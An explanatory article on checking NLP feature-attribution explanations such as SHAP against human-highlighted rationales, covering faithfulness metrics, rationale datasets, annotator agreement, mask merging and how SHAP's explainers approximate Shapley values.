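# Validating feature attribution explanations against human-highlighted rationales in NLP

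## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular input. They give each part of the input a number, called its attribution, which estimates how much that part raised or lowered the output. In natural language processing (NLP), the parts are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. The output is usually the probability of a label, such as "positive" for a film review or "hate speech" for a social media post. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods.

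Researchers who pay annotators to label texts often ask them to highlight the words that justify each label. The highlighted words form a human rationale. Attribution methods also pick out words, by scoring them, so a common way to judge a method is to measure how much its high-scoring words overlap with the human rationale. Researchers generally treat a large overlap as a good sign, but they disagree about what it shows.

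### An example

In an invented example, a classifier labels the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" positive, with a probability of 0.94. Three annotators, A, B and C, also consider it positive, and each highlights the words that support that label.

| Token | SHAP value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.00 | | | |
| plot | -0.02 | | | |
| is | 0.01 | | | |
| thin | -0.20 | | | |
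| but | 0.10 | | | x |
| the | 0.00 | | | |
| acting | 0.08 | | x | x |
| is | 0.02 | | x | |
| wonderful | 0.45 | x | x | x |

The SHAP values here are in units of probability. Lundberg and Lee defined them so that adding the values of all the words to a base value, which is the model's average output before any word is included, gives the output for the whole text. The nine values above sum to 0.44, which added to a base value of 0.50 gives the output of 0.94.

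A highlight records a person's reason for thinking that the label fits the text, while a SHAP value measures how the output of one particular function changes as a word enters the input. Despite this difference, colouring the words by SHAP value gives much the same picture as colouring them by the number of annotators who marked them, with "wonderful" darkest in both.

The SHAP attributions and the human highlights differ on the word "but". SHAP ranks it second among the words that support the label, above "acting", while only annotator C highlighted it. The attribution could still be right, since training reviews that contained "but" may have tended to end on praise, and the model may have learned this pattern. "Thin" has the second-largest effect overall, but nobody highlighted it because its effect is negative and the annotators were looking for evidence in favour of the label.

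### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should keep two properties of an explanation separate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. To show how the two can differ, they imagined a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would distrust predictions explained by punctuation, even though the colouring would be unrelated to how the model works.

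Measuring how convincing an explanation is requires asking people about each one, so many studies instead measure overlap with existing highlights. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes this agreement as a proxy for plausibility, whereas *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), a study of medical text, defines plausibility by overlap, so that greater overlap makes a model more plausible. But overlap can miss convincing explanations. An annotator might well accept "but" as a reason on seeing it coloured, without ever having thought to highlight it. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, a survey by Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), found authors using "plausibility" for persuasiveness, for usefulness and for similarity to human explanations, and a comparison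 with highlights measures only the last of these.

Faithfulness needs a different kind of test. Jacovi and Goldberg held that human judgement should play no part in it, because people who could already tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. The usual approach is to change the input and watch the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the two most common measures their present form. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the set of tokens that an explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when those tokens are removed:

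$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

For the film review, let $r$ be the two tokens with the highest SHAP values, "wonderful" and "but". Suppose that the model gives "The plot is thin the acting is" a probability of 0.30 of being positive. Comprehensiveness is then 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64, a large fall, as one would hope if the model depended on those words. Suppose also that "but wonderful", on its own, gets 0.90. Sufficiency is then 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04. Here a small number is the good result, since it means that the two words nearly suffice for the prediction. (Some papers reverse the sign, so that higher is better.)

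Both measures can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model's confidence rose when the words that supposedly drove its prediction were removed, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency is less odd. If "wonderful" alone got 0.97, its sufficiency would be −0.03, because "thin" would no longer be lowering the probability. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives an example in which the fragment "the greatest family-oriented" gets a higher positive probability than the full text.

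SHAP scores every token rather than selecting a set, so someone has to decide how many tokens go into $r$. DeYoung and colleagues also proposed a version of the test that depends less on this choice. It removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the falls. They ran the same test on random scores for reference.

These tests are useful, but they do not show the model's reasoning directly. Nobody would write "The plot is thin the acting is", and the model's output on it may partly reflect its strangeness. Sun lists this shift in the input among the limits of such tests, along with the loss of useful context and the fact that each test probes only one kind of dependence. The results also should not be expected to match the attributions exactly. The SHAP values of "wonderful" and "but" add up to 0.55, while removing both words lowered the model's output by 0.64. SHAP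 averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, whereas comprehensiveness measures the effect of a single deletion.

### From training aid to benchmark

Human rationales began as a way to reduce the labelling needed to train classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, reasoned that an annotator who has just read a whole film review to label it could mark the reasons with little extra effort. They instructed annotators to highlight the words and phrases that "would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it. One of the researchers highlighted support for the existing labels of 1,800 reviews. They made contrast examples from each review by deleting a highlighted phrase, and trained a classifier to be less sure of the contrast examples than of the original. With 1,600 training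 reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

They also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with some of the text removed. Removing the highlighted phrases from the training texts lowered accuracy, so the highlights held much of the usable evidence. Keeping only the highlighted phrases lowered it even more, so the rest of the text evidently mattered to the classifier too. The researchers thought of highlighting as a noisy process that reflects the annotator's decision "imperfectly and incompletely".

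Two methods for getting a rationale out of a model appeared within months of each other in 2016. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented one of them, LIME, which runs a trained classifier on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to its predictions. LIME is a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains a prediction after the classifier has made it and doesn't change the classifier. SHAP is normally used the same way.

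Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, instead built the selection of words into the model. One component, the generator, picks some words from the text, and a second component, the encoder, has to make the prediction from those words alone. With $z_t = 1$ if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise, training minimises the expected value of

$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

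The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered ones, so that the model tends to select phrases rather than isolated words. The training data contained no human rationales, which were used only to check the results. On beer reviews, 96.3% of the words selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences that people had tagged as describing appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model based on attention weights. This test was easier than it sounds because, as *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) pointed out, reviews often cover each aspect of a beer in a single sentence, so a model can score well by finding the right topic.

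The same paper identified a way for such models to make selections that are short and sufficient but explain nothing. For example, a generator could select the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, and the encoder could then predict the label from the word's position alone. The paper therefore added a condition called comprehensiveness, which requires the words left out to carry much less information about the label than the words selected. To enforce it, the researchers added a third component that predicts the label from the words left out, and trained the generator to make those predictions fail.

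DeYoung and colleagues adopted both conditions, expressed them as the formulas above, and applied them to explanations from any source. Their comprehensiveness measure also relies on contrast examples like those Zaidan and colleagues had used to train classifiers. The ERASER benchmark put seven existing datasets into one format, with labels and human rationales for each. Their inputs range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to clinical trial reports averaging 4,761. ERASER also standardized the measures of overlap with the human rationales. Researchers had previously used different datasets and measures, which made their results hard to compare. Recent work such as *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) still draws on ERASER's measures.

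For models that select their own words, DeYoung and colleagues reported only the overlap with human rationales and left out the faithfulness tests, reasoning that we already know which words the predictor saw. But as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, the selection shows which words the classifier received, not how it used them. This difference matters in the first-word, last-word trick. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted every claim of built-in interpretability to be tested in the same way as post-hoc methods.

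### The procedure and its two uses

For a post-hoc method such as SHAP, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Annotators label a text and highlight the words that support the label.
2. Researchers merge the highlights into a reference mask, which has one value per token: 0 or 1, or the share of annotators who marked it.
3. A classifier predicts a label for the same text.
4. The attribution method scores every token for the predicted class.
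5. Researchers bring the scores and the mask into a comparable form. They join word pieces into words, decide what to do with negative scores, and rescale.
6. They choose a cut-off above which a token counts as highlighted, or keep the scores as a ranking.
7. They compute the overlap and set it against what chance and human agreement would give.

In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) computed SHAP values for several classifiers on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts with labels and human highlights. They set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to between 0 and 1. They then scored the ranking of tokens against the human highlights. For a second measure, they counted every token at or above the post's median score as highlighted. They treated the human highlights as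 evidence for evaluation and did not claim that they were the true causes of the model's output.

People use this procedure for two purposes. The first is to test attribution methods: researchers hold the classifier fixed, run several methods on it, and prefer the one whose scores best match the highlights. Lundberg and Lee similarly compared SHAP and other methods with explanations from people who understood the model. Those people were explaining the model, whereas annotators who highlight a film review have usually never seen the classifier and are explaining the label.

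The comparison's other purpose is to test the classifier. This use assumes the attribution method is reliable and looks for signs that the classifier relies on the wrong evidence. In the classic example, from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, an accident of the dataset that would not hold elsewhere. A human reader sees at once that these words are irrelevant, and comparing attributions with human highlights can automate that judgement over thousands of texts.

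Each use assumes what the other tests. Suppose SHAP had given the 0.45 to "The" and nothing to "wonderful". The overlap with the highlights would be poor, for at least two possible reasons. SHAP may have misdescribed a sensible classifier, or it may have correctly described a classifier that had learned to rely on an accidental pattern in its training data. The overlap score can't distinguish between these. Deleting "The" and checking whether the probability falls would help to do so, and it requires no highlights.

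## How human highlights are collected and turned into a reference

Annotators who agree that a film review is positive can still highlight very different words, depending on what the researchers asked them to mark. The instructions therefore influence every overlap score computed from those highlights.

### Instructions

Most projects ask annotators to highlight enough evidence to justify the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues quote instructions from several of them. One project asked annotators to mark enough to give "convincing support" for the label, without going out of their way to mark everything. Another wanted highlights that were short and coherent "yet sufficient for supporting the label". Very few projects asked for all the relevant words. An annotator who needs only enough evidence can stop at "wonderful", as annotator A did in the example review. If asked for all the evidence,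 the same person might add "acting" and perhaps "but".

DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for part of Movie Reviews, a dataset that grew out of work by Zaidan and colleagues. The original highlights cover 7.45% of the tokens in 150 validation reviews, and the average marked passage is 6.6 tokens long. The exhaustive highlights cover 19.10% of the tokens in 50 reviews, and the average passage is 12.8 tokens long. For clinical trial reports, the share of tokens highlighted went from 1.38% to 4.47%. The instruction to mark all the evidence probably explains most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the annotators were different people. When a reference contains only enough evidence to support the label, a token outside it may still be a good reason for the label, and an attribution method that finds that token will seem to have made a mistake.

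Researchers also have to decide who chooses the label. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), annotators picked a label for each text and then highlighted the words that supported their choice. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators received the label along with the text. For the dataset introduced in *HateXplain* (2020), annotators first labelled the posts, and the highlighters then worked from the majority label.

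If annotators choose the label, those who choose different labels will highlight different evidence. Someone who thought the example review was negative would mark "plot is thin", and merging that with the highlights of A, B and C would give a mask that supports neither label. Supplying the label avoids this problem, but some annotators then have to justify a label they disagree with.

The supplied label may also be wrong, which makes the highlights that justify it a poor standard for judging a model that predicts the correct label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with HateXplain's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with a background in hate speech detection reviewed those 597 posts and found 335 problematic cases, or 17% of the test set. The share could be higher, because they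 did not review posts where the classifier agreed with the label.

Finally, annotators can mark words or whole sentences. FEVER contains claims with Wikipedia passages that support or refute them, and MultiRC contains questions about a passage with possible answers to judge true or false. The evidence in both consists of whole sentences, so the mask includes every word in a chosen sentence, even "the" and "of". The example review is a single sentence, so a sentence-level highlight would cover all nine tokens and could not separate a good attribution from a bad one. Herrewijnen and colleagues advise against comparing rationales of different granularity for this reason.

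### The rules of e-SNLI

Each item in e-SNLI consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise may imply the hypothesis (entailment), contradict it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, set different highlighting rules for each label:

- For entailment, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the premise. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adds that they could also highlight words in the hypothesis and that the researchers encouraged this.
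- For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

The neutral rule was meant to stress the asymmetry between the sentences and to stop workers from confusing them, but it can exclude relevant words from the reference. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The annotator explained that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother", but was not allowed to highlight "child" or "woman", which are in the premise. If a classifier compared "woman" with "mother", an accurate attribution would give weight to both, and scoring it against the reference would count "woman" as an error.

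Camburu and colleagues mainly wanted good written explanations. Annotators had to highlight words and then use them in an explanation, and the rules helped the researchers filter out bad explanations. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, lists the rules under quality control.

The amount of evidence required also depended on the label. For entailment, the explanation had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, while for neutral and contradiction one valid reason was enough. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found that highlights covered close to 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral pairs. They expected e-SNLI's highlights to be complete because they believed annotators had to identify all relevant tokens. However, it is doubtful that the highlights are complete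 for neutral and contradictory pairs, since annotators needed to give only one reason.

### The main datasets

The table gives the average text length in tokens and the rationale density, the share of a text's tokens that people highlighted. Most of these figures come from Carton and colleagues. Those for CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, come from DeYoung and colleagues, as do all the kappa values. The two alpha values come from *Disagreeing Rationales*, by Muscato and colleagues. Kappa and alpha both measure agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

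| Dataset | Labels | Text length | Density | Unit | Agreement on highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | positive, negative | 774 | 11.3% | words and phrases | κ 0.71 (96 texts) |
| WikiAttack | personal attack, no attack | 52 | 19.1% | words | – |
| MultiRC | answer true, false | 322 | 22.9% | sentences | κ 0.73 (99 texts) |
| HateXplain | hate, offensive, normal | 23 | 5.5 of 23.4 tokens | words and phrases | α 0.49 |
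| FEVER | claim supported, refuted | 321 | 24.0% | sentences | κ 0.85 (24 texts) |
| e-SNLI | entailment, contradiction, neutral | 21 | 25.2% | words | κ 0.74 (9,807 texts) |
| CoS-E | five possible answers | 28 | 26.6% | words and phrases | κ 0.62 (100 texts) |
| SST | positive, negative | 19 | 34.6% | phrases | – |
| SST-2 subset | positive, negative | – | – | words | – |
| HateBRXplain | offensive, not offensive | – | – | words | α 0.62 |

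Highlight density depends on how researchers calculate it. Texts in WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments, average 51.8 tokens, of which 6.5 are highlighted, or 13%. The table has 19.1% because Carton and colleagues evidently calculated the share for each text and then averaged the shares, which gives short and long comments equal weight. For e-SNLI, *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) gives a density of 18%, using only entailment and contradiction pairs. Leaving out the sparsely highlighted neutral pairs should have raised the figure above 25.2%, so the two papers presumably counted words differently.

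SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains sentences from film reviews. People rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence's grammatical tree, and Carton and colleagues used a heuristic to turn the strongly rated phrases into a mask. SST's 34.6% comes from this mask, not from words people highlighted. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* had 156 people highlight words in a subset of SST-2, the two-label version, giving 1,578 annotations. It also collected 3,000 annotations for CoS-E and 2,880 for DynaSent, another sentiment dataset. Two papers that both report overlap with human rationales on SST may therefore be using quite different references.

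### How well annotators agree

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$, here the share of tokens on which two masks match, with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The kappa values in the table run from 0.62 to 0.85, which DeYoung and colleagues describe as substantial or better. But the highest, for FEVER, is based on 24 documents, and only e-SNLI's is based on more than 100. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team highlighted a sample themselves and compared the result with the existing highlights. The Movie Reviews figure measures agreement between the two people hired to make exhaustive highlights, so it is weak evidence about the original highlights that make up the training set.

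For Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority. This inflates agreement, because each annotator's own vote helps form the majority. In Movie Reviews, individual annotators had marked 99% of the words in the majority mask, which suggests that the "majority" of two people was whatever both had marked. In the example review, B and C match on seven of the nine tokens, and the kappa between them is 0.50. If they were the only annotators, the majority would be the two words both marked, "acting" and "wonderful", and the kappa between either annotator and that majority would be 0.73.

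Published agreement figures for HateXplain conflict. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, cites an alpha of 0.46 for rationales, but the original paper reports this number for class labels. For highlights, *HateXplain* reports an average overlap of 0.54 between pairs of annotators, compared with 0.36 for a random baseline. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for highlights, which is the one to use rather than 0.46. They also report 0.42 for the labels, where the original has 0.46, so they probably recalculated both.

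The original paper measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens that both annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports a token IoU between annotators of 0.67 for HateBRXplain and 0.35 for HateXplain, well below 0.54. Different ways of combining three annotators may account for some of the gap. In the example review, IoU is 1/3 for A and B, 1/3 for A and C, and 1/2 for B and C, for an average of 0.39. Computed over all three annotators at once, IoU is 0.25, because all three marked only one of the four words that anyone marked.

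Even at the higher figure for HateXplain, two people who highlight the same post often choose different words. Agreement is better for HateBRXplain, a set of Brazilian Instagram comments, possibly because it had two expert annotators and a simpler choice of labels. Training can also raise agreement. Agreement for *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in three languages, was substantial after the researchers held extra guidance sessions and had annotators redo their highlights. Some of that agreement must come from the annotators learning what the researchers wanted them to mark.

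### Merging several annotators into one mask

Once several people have highlighted a text, researchers usually merge the results in one of three ways. A majority mask keeps the tokens that most annotators marked, and a union mask keeps those that anyone marked. A soft mask gives each token the share of annotators who marked it. For the example review, the five tokens that nobody marked get 0 in all three masks, and the other four get these values:

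| Token | Marked by | Majority | Union | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | C | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| acting | B, C | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| is (second) | B | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| wonderful | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The density is 22% with the majority mask and 44% with the union mask. The choice of mask also affects how well the attributions match the human highlights. "Wonderful" and "but" have the highest SHAP values. The union mask contains both, while the majority mask contains only "wonderful".

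*Disagreeing Rationales* describes majority voting as the standard setup. Voting removes slips and personal quirks, but it can produce a mask that no annotator would have given. In the example, the majority mask is "acting" and "wonderful", but none of the three people highlighted exactly those words. In a long review with many passages that support its label, three annotators who each mark just enough evidence could all pick different passages, which would leave the majority mask empty.

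A union mask would keep all those passages, so it better fits instructions that ask only for enough evidence, but it would also keep every mistaken highlight. With two annotators, whether the majority mask differs from the union depends on how the code defines a majority. A token that only one of them marked has a share of exactly 0.5. If the rule is "at least half", the token stays and the result is the same as the union. If it is "more than half", only the tokens that both marked remain.

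Soft masks keep the disagreement between annotators visible. HateXplain averages the annotators' highlights and rescales the averages into weights that sum to 1 over the post. The values in a soft mask record only how many people marked a word, not how strong the evidence is. "But" gets 0.33 because one person in three marked it, and that person may have thought it just as important as "wonderful". With three annotators there are also only four possible shares, so a soft mask is much coarser than a list of SHAP values.

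Some datasets have few annotations per example to merge. e-SNLI has three for each validation and test pair but only one for each training pair, so each training mask reflects one person's choices.

### When the correct highlight is empty

Sometimes the evidence for a label is the absence of something, which annotators cannot highlight. WikiAttack annotators had to highlight personal attacks, so they were right to highlight nothing in a polite comment. Carton and colleagues found that highlights covered 35% of the tokens in comments with an attack and less than 5% in the others. The average of 19.1% is not typical of either group. Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the label depends partly on information missing from the premise.

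Empty reference masks are a problem for overlap scores. IoU is zero if the attribution method selects even one token, and undefined if it selects none. SHAP rarely gives every token a value of zero. If the model's output for "harmless" is above the base value, some tokens must receive positive values to make up the difference.

Many researchers therefore leave these texts out. Mihaila used only the hateful and offensive posts from HateXplain and only the ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, which also contains grammatical ones. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) drops neutral tweets from a sentiment dataset because they had no highlights, but also tries a version with all the labels. *HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) provides highlights for the 3,500 offensive comments but not for the other 3,500. *X-MuTeST*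 instead gives every token in a non-hateful post a 0.

Leaving the texts out is reasonable, but it leaves the classifier's evidence for one of its labels unchecked. A model could call posts normal because they contain a web link, and a comparison restricted to hateful posts would miss this. Filling the mask with zeros instead turns an error in the label into an error in the reference. Some of the disputed HateXplain posts were labelled normal but contained derogatory language about a group. An all-zero mask for such a post would be wrong, and an attribution method would be penalised for pointing to the derogatory words.

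### References written by language models

Careful highlighting takes time. For DeYoung and colleagues, annotators spent about 5 minutes exhaustively highlighting a film review, and medical professionals spent about 31 minutes on a clinical trial report, at an average cost of $13. Mihaila needed thousands of highlighted texts to train an explanation method and had a language model write most of them.

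Mihaila compared several models with the human highlights in HateXplain and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mihaila then highlighted 30 examples by hand for each of the datasets SST-2 and CoLA, and used them to refine the prompt. Claude predicted a label for each training text and highlighted the words that justified it. Mihaila discarded the texts that Claude labeled wrongly, which left 5,971 training examples for SST-2 and 2,426 for CoLA. This filter removes rationales for wrong answers, but it probably also removes many of the harder texts.

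On the SST-2 validation examples, Claude marked 77% of the words that people had highlighted. People had highlighted only 58% of the words it marked, so it marked a good deal more than they did. Both figures were higher on CoLA, at 92% and 85%, perhaps because a grammatical error is easier to locate than the source of a sentiment.

*Learning to Explain* is less clear about how people contributed to the test references, which matter more for evaluation. The main text describes two people annotating the test sets independently, but according to the appendix, two people verified rationales that the language model had already written, for 195 examples from SST-2 and 51 from CoLA. The test sets contain 436 and 161 examples, so the check described in the appendix covered less than half of each.

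The two people reached an alpha of 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA. If they were checking drafts, these values aren't comparable with the 0.49 for HateXplain, where annotators started from unmarked text. Two reviewers who both accept most of a draft will agree even if neither would have chosen those words alone. High overlap between an attribution method and the resulting reference could then mean only that the method picks the same words as Claude. Having other people highlight a sample of the same texts without seeing the drafts would show how much the drafts had influenced the reviewers.

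## How SHAP and other methods score each token

SHAP takes its scoring rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the tokens of a text, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output with every token hidden. A token's effect usually depends on which other tokens are visible, so the rule averages that effect over all combinations of them.

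### The Shapley value

Let $F$ be the set of tokens in the text, and let $f(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are visible. In slightly simplified notation, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value of token $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when token $i$ is added to the tokens in $S$. The sum covers every set $S$ that leaves out $i$, including the empty set. The fraction weights each change by the probability that, if tokens are added one at a time in random order, the tokens added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. The Shapley value of token $i$ is therefore the average change in output when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

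The exact Shapley calculation is short for a two-word text because the words can be added in only two orders. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.5 with no words visible, 0.4 with only "not" visible, 0.9 with only "good" visible, and 0.1 with the full text "not good" visible.

| Order of appearance | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.30 |
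| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The two values add up to −0.40, the fall from 0.5 to 0.1. "Good" gets a positive value even though the phrase means the opposite, because it raises the probability by 0.40 when added first and lowers it by only 0.30 when added after "not".

With two classes, the probability of the negative class is one minus that of the positive class, so every value changes sign. For the negative class, "not" gets +0.45 and "good" gets −0.05. An annotator explaining why "not good" is negative would highlight both words, but only "not" has a positive score, even though the classifier is right and the attributions contain no approximation error. The annotator reads "not good" as a phrase, while SHAP gives half the weight in its value for "good" to the word's effect when "not" is hidden.

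Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a base value plus one number per feature, only Shapley values have local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the base value and the feature numbers add up to the output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number does not fall. None of these properties concerns what a reader would find relevant, so the theorem is no reason to expect Shapley values to match human highlights. It also applies only once someone has chosen what the model receives in place of a hidden token.

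### What replaces a hidden word

A classifier cannot read a text with gaps in it. One older use of Shapley values in statistics avoids this problem by training a new model for every subset of features, which is infeasible for a large language model. Lundberg and Lee instead define $f(S)$ as the average output over all inputs that share the visible features. For the film review with only "wonderful" visible, that would be the average output over all reviews with "wonderful" in that position. Since this average is hard to compute, they suggest simplifying assumptions. If the features are assumed to be independent, one can fill the gaps with values from other examples and average the outputs.

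Software for text usually simplifies further. Lundberg and Lee's method is available as a Python library, also called SHAP, which hides tokens with a component called a masker. According to its documentation, the text masker replaces each hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. A mask token is a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during their initial training. The masker returns a single altered text, so nothing is averaged. The base value is therefore the model's output when every word is masked, and it varies from text to text. In *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example in SHAP's documentation, it is 0.44 for one film review and 0.46 for another.

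The same example shows how much the replacement can matter. The classifier gives "I like this movie." a positive probability of 0.994. Replacing "like" and "this" with two mask tokens lowers the probability to 0.646, but replacing both words with one ellipsis lowers it only to 0.985. "Like this" would therefore look important with the mask tokens and almost irrelevant with the ellipsis.

Other options are to delete hidden words or to sample substitutes for them. Deletion is simple, but it leaves fragments such as "The plot is thin the acting is". Sampled substitutes can keep the sentence plausible. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes replacing place names with other place names, and points out that this changes what the scores mean. If "dull" and "competent" can replace "wonderful", the attribution of "wonderful" measures its effect compared with other adjectives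 rather than with no adjective. An annotator who highlights a word has not explicitly made either comparison, so it is unclear which option allows the fairest comparison with human rationales.

### Why SHAP approximates, and how

A text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets. The nine-word film review has 512, which a computer can evaluate quickly. A HateXplain post of 23 tokens has about 8.4 million, and the number of subsets for a 774-token film review has more than 230 digits. SHAP values for real texts are therefore estimates, and the library offers several ways to compute them.

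One way is to sample orders. According to its documentation, SHAP's Permutation explainer reveals the tokens in a random order and then in the reverse order, recording how much each one changes the output. The table for "not good" does the same, so one forward and one reverse pass give the exact answer there, as they do for any model in which words interact only in pairs. Where three or more words interact, more random orders give better estimates. Each forward and reverse cycle takes $2(n+1)$ model evaluations, or 20 for the film review, and the values always add up correctly.

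Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together by regression. It hides random subsets of tokens, records the outputs, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per token. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients are the Shapley values if a subset with $s$ of the $n$ tokens visible has the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

and the regression includes every subset. The weight is largest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. For nine tokens, a subset with one visible token weighs 35 times as much as a subset with four. The empty and full texts have infinite weight, which forces the values to add up. Lundberg and Lee found that this method needs fewer model evaluations than the older approach of sampling for each feature separately.

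Two defaults of Kernel SHAP matter for comparisons with highlights. According to the documentation of SHAP's Kernel explainer, it evaluates $2n + 2048$ samples per text, which for a 23-token post is 2,094 of the 8.4 million subsets. Since version 0.47.0, it also selects only ten features. People highlighted dozens of tokens in a typical text from Movie Reviews, so ten scored tokens cannot cover most of them. A researcher who keeps this default could mistake its effect for a disagreement between the model and the annotators.

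For text, the SHAP library uses the Partition explainer by default (SHAP, *Partition explainer*). It arranges the tokens in a tree, with single tokens at the bottom, phrases above them and the whole text at the top. Starting from the top, it splits the text into two groups, for example "The plot is thin" and "but the acting is wonderful". It measures each group's effect once with the other group hidden and once with it visible, then averages the two results. It splits each group in the same way until it reaches single tokens.

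The results are called Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. They can differ from ordinary Shapley values because the tree limits which combinations of tokens the explainer tests. When the explainer divides the credit within "but the acting is wonderful", it shows or hides "The plot is thin" only as a block. According to the documentation of SHAP's Partition explainer, running time grows with the square of the number of tokens for a balanced tree, but exponentially for exact Kernel SHAP.

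Even so, long texts need more model evaluations than SHAP allows. An older version of its source file *_partition.py* sets a default limit of 500 per text, enough for roughly two dozen tokens. The explainer uses them on the groups of tokens with the largest effects. When it reaches the limit, it divides the credit for each unsplit group equally among the group's tokens. In the documentation's sentiment example, the phrase "it is to good" gets 1.448 in log-odds, or 0.362 for each of its four words. "To" therefore scores as high as "good", and a comparison with human highlights would probably count this as an error by the model or by SHAP.

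Dividing a phrase's score equally among its words can also improve the match with human highlights. Suppose the explainer runs out of evaluations before splitting "not good", which has a total score of +0.40 for the negative class. Each word then gets +0.20, so both count as evidence for the negative label. These scores match what a person would highlight, but the exact Shapley values do not. Closer agreement with people therefore does not show that the scores were calculated more accurately. A study that uses SHAP should state which explainer it used, what replaced the hidden tokens, and how many model evaluations it allowed.

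### The choice of output

An attribution method explains a single number, most commonly the probability $p$ that a classifier assigns to a class, or the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds stretch the probability scale near 0 and 1. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 2.20 to the log-odds, while the much smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40. Words that make an already confident model more confident therefore get relatively more credit when the method explains log-odds.

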